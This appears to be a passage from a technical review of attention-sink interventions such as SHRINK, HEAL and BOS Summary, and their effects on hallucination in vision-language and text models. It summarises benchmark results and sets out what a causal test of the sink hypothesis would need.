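A sink attracts attention through its key. *Beyond the Sink Token* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) reports that copying the sink's key to another prompt token in Qwen2.5-VL-3B raised that token's attention from about 0.02% to 3–5%. Copying the sink's value vector had almost no effect.

Their method, SHRINK, reduces the part of each key that points in the sink's direction. If $u$ is a vector of length one in that direction, the new key is

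$$k_j' = k_j - \beta\,(k_j \cdot u)\,u$$

The edit applies only in heads that give at least 20% of their attention to the image or to the question and answer options. It changes the ratio of token $i$'s attention to any two tokens $j$ and $m$:

$$\Delta \log\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{im}} = -\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,(q_i \cdot u)\,\bigl((k_j-k_m)\cdot u\bigr)$$

Editing only the sink's key would change the sink's weight $s$ but not $\pi$, the distribution of attention over the other tokens. SHRINK changes both, so comparing the two edits would show how much of the benefit comes from weakening the sink alone.

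| Model | POPE, no edit (%) | POPE, SHRINK (%) | Average gain on five benchmarks, sink key only (points) | Average gain on five benchmarks, all keys (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 61.2 | 63.1 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.9 | 81.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.3 | 86.5 | Similar to all keys | 0.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 84.3 | 84.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

Changing attention had a small effect on object hallucination, from a gain of 1.9 points to a loss of 0.1. In three of the four models, weakening only the sink helped less than editing all keys. Gains were larger on questions about spatial relations. The scoring counted unfinished or ambiguous answers as wrong, so some of the improvement may come from answers that are easier to score.

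Shrinking keys along the sink's direction raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks by 4.6 points in LLaVA-OneVision and 3.6 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. As a control, shrinking them along random directions changed it by less than 1 point either way, so the direction matters. The amount of attention moved doesn't predict the benefit. The sink lost a similar amount of attention in Gemma and LLaVA-OneVision, but in the main test on the same nine benchmarks, Gemma gained 0.8 points and LLaVA-OneVision gained 5.1.

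### Changing what tokens pass on

HEAL rescales the value vectors in the layer it edits and leaves that layer's attention weights unchanged. Qin and colleagues first measure how much the image and the text contribute to each head's output by replacing the image tokens, the text tokens or both with noise and seeing how much the output changes. They call heads in which neither source clearly dominates "synergy heads". In these heads, the image contribution averaged 0.43 for correct words and 0.28 for hallucinated ones, while the text contribution averaged 0.54 for correct words and 0.62 for hallucinated ones.

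HEAL moves each synergy head towards a target image share $\alpha$ by multiplying the image's value vectors by $\beta$ and the text's by $\gamma$:

$$\beta = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha_{\text{vis}}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha_{\text{vis}}}$$

Here $\alpha_{\text{vis}}$ is the image's current share. If it is 0.3 and the target is 0.5, the image's value vectors become 1.67 times as long and the text's 0.71 times as long.

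Across five models, HEAL lowered CHAIR$_S$ by 1.9 to 14.1 points. The largest drop was in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where recall also rose and caption length hardly changed. Scores on LLaVA-Bench, a general test of answers about images, rose by 0.6 to 2.7 points. Setting the target too high can make the text ungrammatical, and HEAL can't recover details that the vision encoder has lost.

The researchers also pushed the balance in the other direction. With a target of 0.3, LLaVA-Bench scores fell from 72.5 to 72.1 in LLaVA-1.5 and from 76.8 to 75.6 in Qwen2.5-VL. In individual examples, reducing the image's share made a correct answer hallucinate. On CHAIR, hallucinations first became rarer as the target rose and then more common again. This is fairly good evidence that the balance between image and text affects hallucination. Since the edit leaves row entropies and column sums in that layer unchanged,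 it also shows that hallucinations can become rarer without any direct change to either. (Attention in later layers can still change, because those layers receive different vectors.)

Another method adds information about the prompt to BOS, which normally carries none. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) lets BOS attend to the whole prompt in one layer while the model processes it, so tokens that attend to BOS in later layers receive information about the image and the question.

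The table compares the POPE accuracy (in percent) of BOS Summary and two other methods. ZeroTuning rescales the attention that the first token receives, while SinkTrack adds information to the first token's vector. All three used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before answering.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | ZeroTuning | SinkTrack | BOS Summary |
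|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.5 | 84.9 | 85.7 | 86.5 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.2 | 88.1 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 89.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 83.9 | 82.2 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.6 | 85.1 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.7 |

No method has a consistent advantage. BOS Summary changed accuracy by −0.4 to +1.2 points compared with chain-of-thought prompting alone, and many of these differences are within the variation between runs. But it had the highest accuracy for all four models on two benchmarks of general understanding and multi-step reasoning.

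BOS Summary also reduced attention to BOS in later layers, without editing the attention weights. As with SHRINK, the size of the shift didn't predict the benefit. In Qwen3-VL, attention to BOS fell by 52 percentage points, and average accuracy was 1.4 points above the best alternative. In the text-only Llama-3.1-8B, attention to BOS fell by only 2 points, but accuracy was 3.6 points above the best alternative. The information BOS carries may therefore matter at least as much as the amount of attention it gets.

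### Heads that disagree

Changing attention the same way in every head rests on the assumption that each head benefits. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. For each head, they measured the shares of a word's attention that went to the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the words generated so far. They then checked whether a larger share for each source was associated with hallucinated or correct words.

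Within the same model, more attention to the image was associated with hallucination in some heads and with correct answers in others. The overall association also reversed between captions and POPE questions, and the layers where it was strongest differed between the two models.

Averaging the heads in each layer hid part of this information. The table gives AUROC scores for linear detectors on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last column uses each head's divergence from even attention, $\log n - H$, which van Dijk also used for text models.

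| Benchmark | Attention shares, heads averaged | Attention shares, heads separate | Divergence from even attention, heads separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| AMBER | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| M-HalDetect | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| COCO captions | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

POPE and AMBER consist of yes-or-no questions, while the other two use captions. Averaging lowered scores by only 2 points on POPE but by 10 on COCO captions. Attention entropy in separate heads predicted errors well, though not as well as the four attention shares. The length of each head's output vector scored much lower, between 0.54 and 0.76.

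These results are hard to explain by a single cause, such as too little attention to the image or an overly strong attention sink. When the researchers grouped the hallucinated words in LLaVA-1.5's captions by attention pattern, one group attended unusually strongly to the image, another too little to it, and a third mostly to the generated text. Boosting image attention in every head could help with the second group but might make the first worse. This may be one reason methods that push attention in opposite directions can both lower CHAIR.

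The detector can also correct yes-or-no answers. Reversing every answer it flagged raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 score on POPE from 86.4 to 89.3. But this changes the answer without changing attention, so it isn't evidence that unusual attention causes hallucination. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the unusual attention could cause the hallucination, result from it, or be part of a self-correction process.

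### What a causal test would need

Lowering a sink's column sum also changes the head's output. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of a token's attention to a sink whose value vector is zero. Lowering that share to 0.4 raises the weight on the other tokens from 0.2 to 0.6, which triples the head's output. Multiplying the output by three would have the same effect without changing any attention weights. If both edits reduced hallucinations equally, the problem would be the head's weak output rather than the sink's large column sum.

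A convincing experiment would include this comparison, along with equally large edits to other tokens or heads. It would also make the opposite change and check whether hallucinations become more common. SHRINK includes random edits but measures their effect on average accuracy across mostly general benchmarks. HEAL makes the opposite change, but to value vectors.

Row entropy is even harder to isolate, and none of these methods sets it to a chosen value. SPAR changes it as a side effect of editing columns. Lei and colleagues use the entropy of the model's next-word prediction, not of its attention, to decide when to increase attention to the image.

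### Text-only tasks

In their experiments on BOS, Zhu and colleagues also tested two models on tasks without images. Llama-3.1-8B is a text-only model, while Gemma-3-12B can also process images. The tasks were reading comprehension, logic, mathematics and QuAC, a set of conversational questions about a supplied passage. The averages below combine accuracy on the first three with QuAC's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer.

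| Method | Llama, average | Llama, QuAC | Gemma, average | Gemma, QuAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 52.4 | 51.6 | 59.1 | 58.8 |
| Chain of thought | 56.2 | 42.7 | 68.0 | 57.6 |
| ZeroTuning | 56.8 | 43.6 | 69.3 | 54.7 |
| SinkTrack | 57.3 | 44.2 | 69.2 | 54.7 |
| BOS Summary | 60.9 | 48.7 | 70.8 | 58.7 |

ZeroTuning is the closest test of column sums, because it directly changes how much attention the first token receives. It raised the average score by 0.6 points in Llama and 1.3 in Gemma, compared with chain-of-thought prompting alone. BOS Summary, which changes the information that token carries, raised it by 4.7 and 2.8 points. On QuAC, the task closest to a faithfulness test, none of the three methods beat answering directly.

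These scores measure reading and reasoning, and a wrong answer isn't necessarily a hallucination. Huang (2026) reviews 116 works in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* and concludes that researchers must measure faithfulness to a source, factual correctness, informativeness and answer coverage separately. For instance, a model that declines to answer half of all questions may make fewer false claims without answering any more questions correctly.

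None of these text-only tests measures how often a model makes false claims from memory, so they can't show that changing entropy or column sums reduces factual errors. Researchers could test this directly by rescaling attention to BOS while a model answers short factual questions, such as those in SimpleQA, and counting wrong answers and refusals separately. Repeating the test with the attention weights unchanged but the head outputs rescaled by the same amount would show whether the column sum itself matters.
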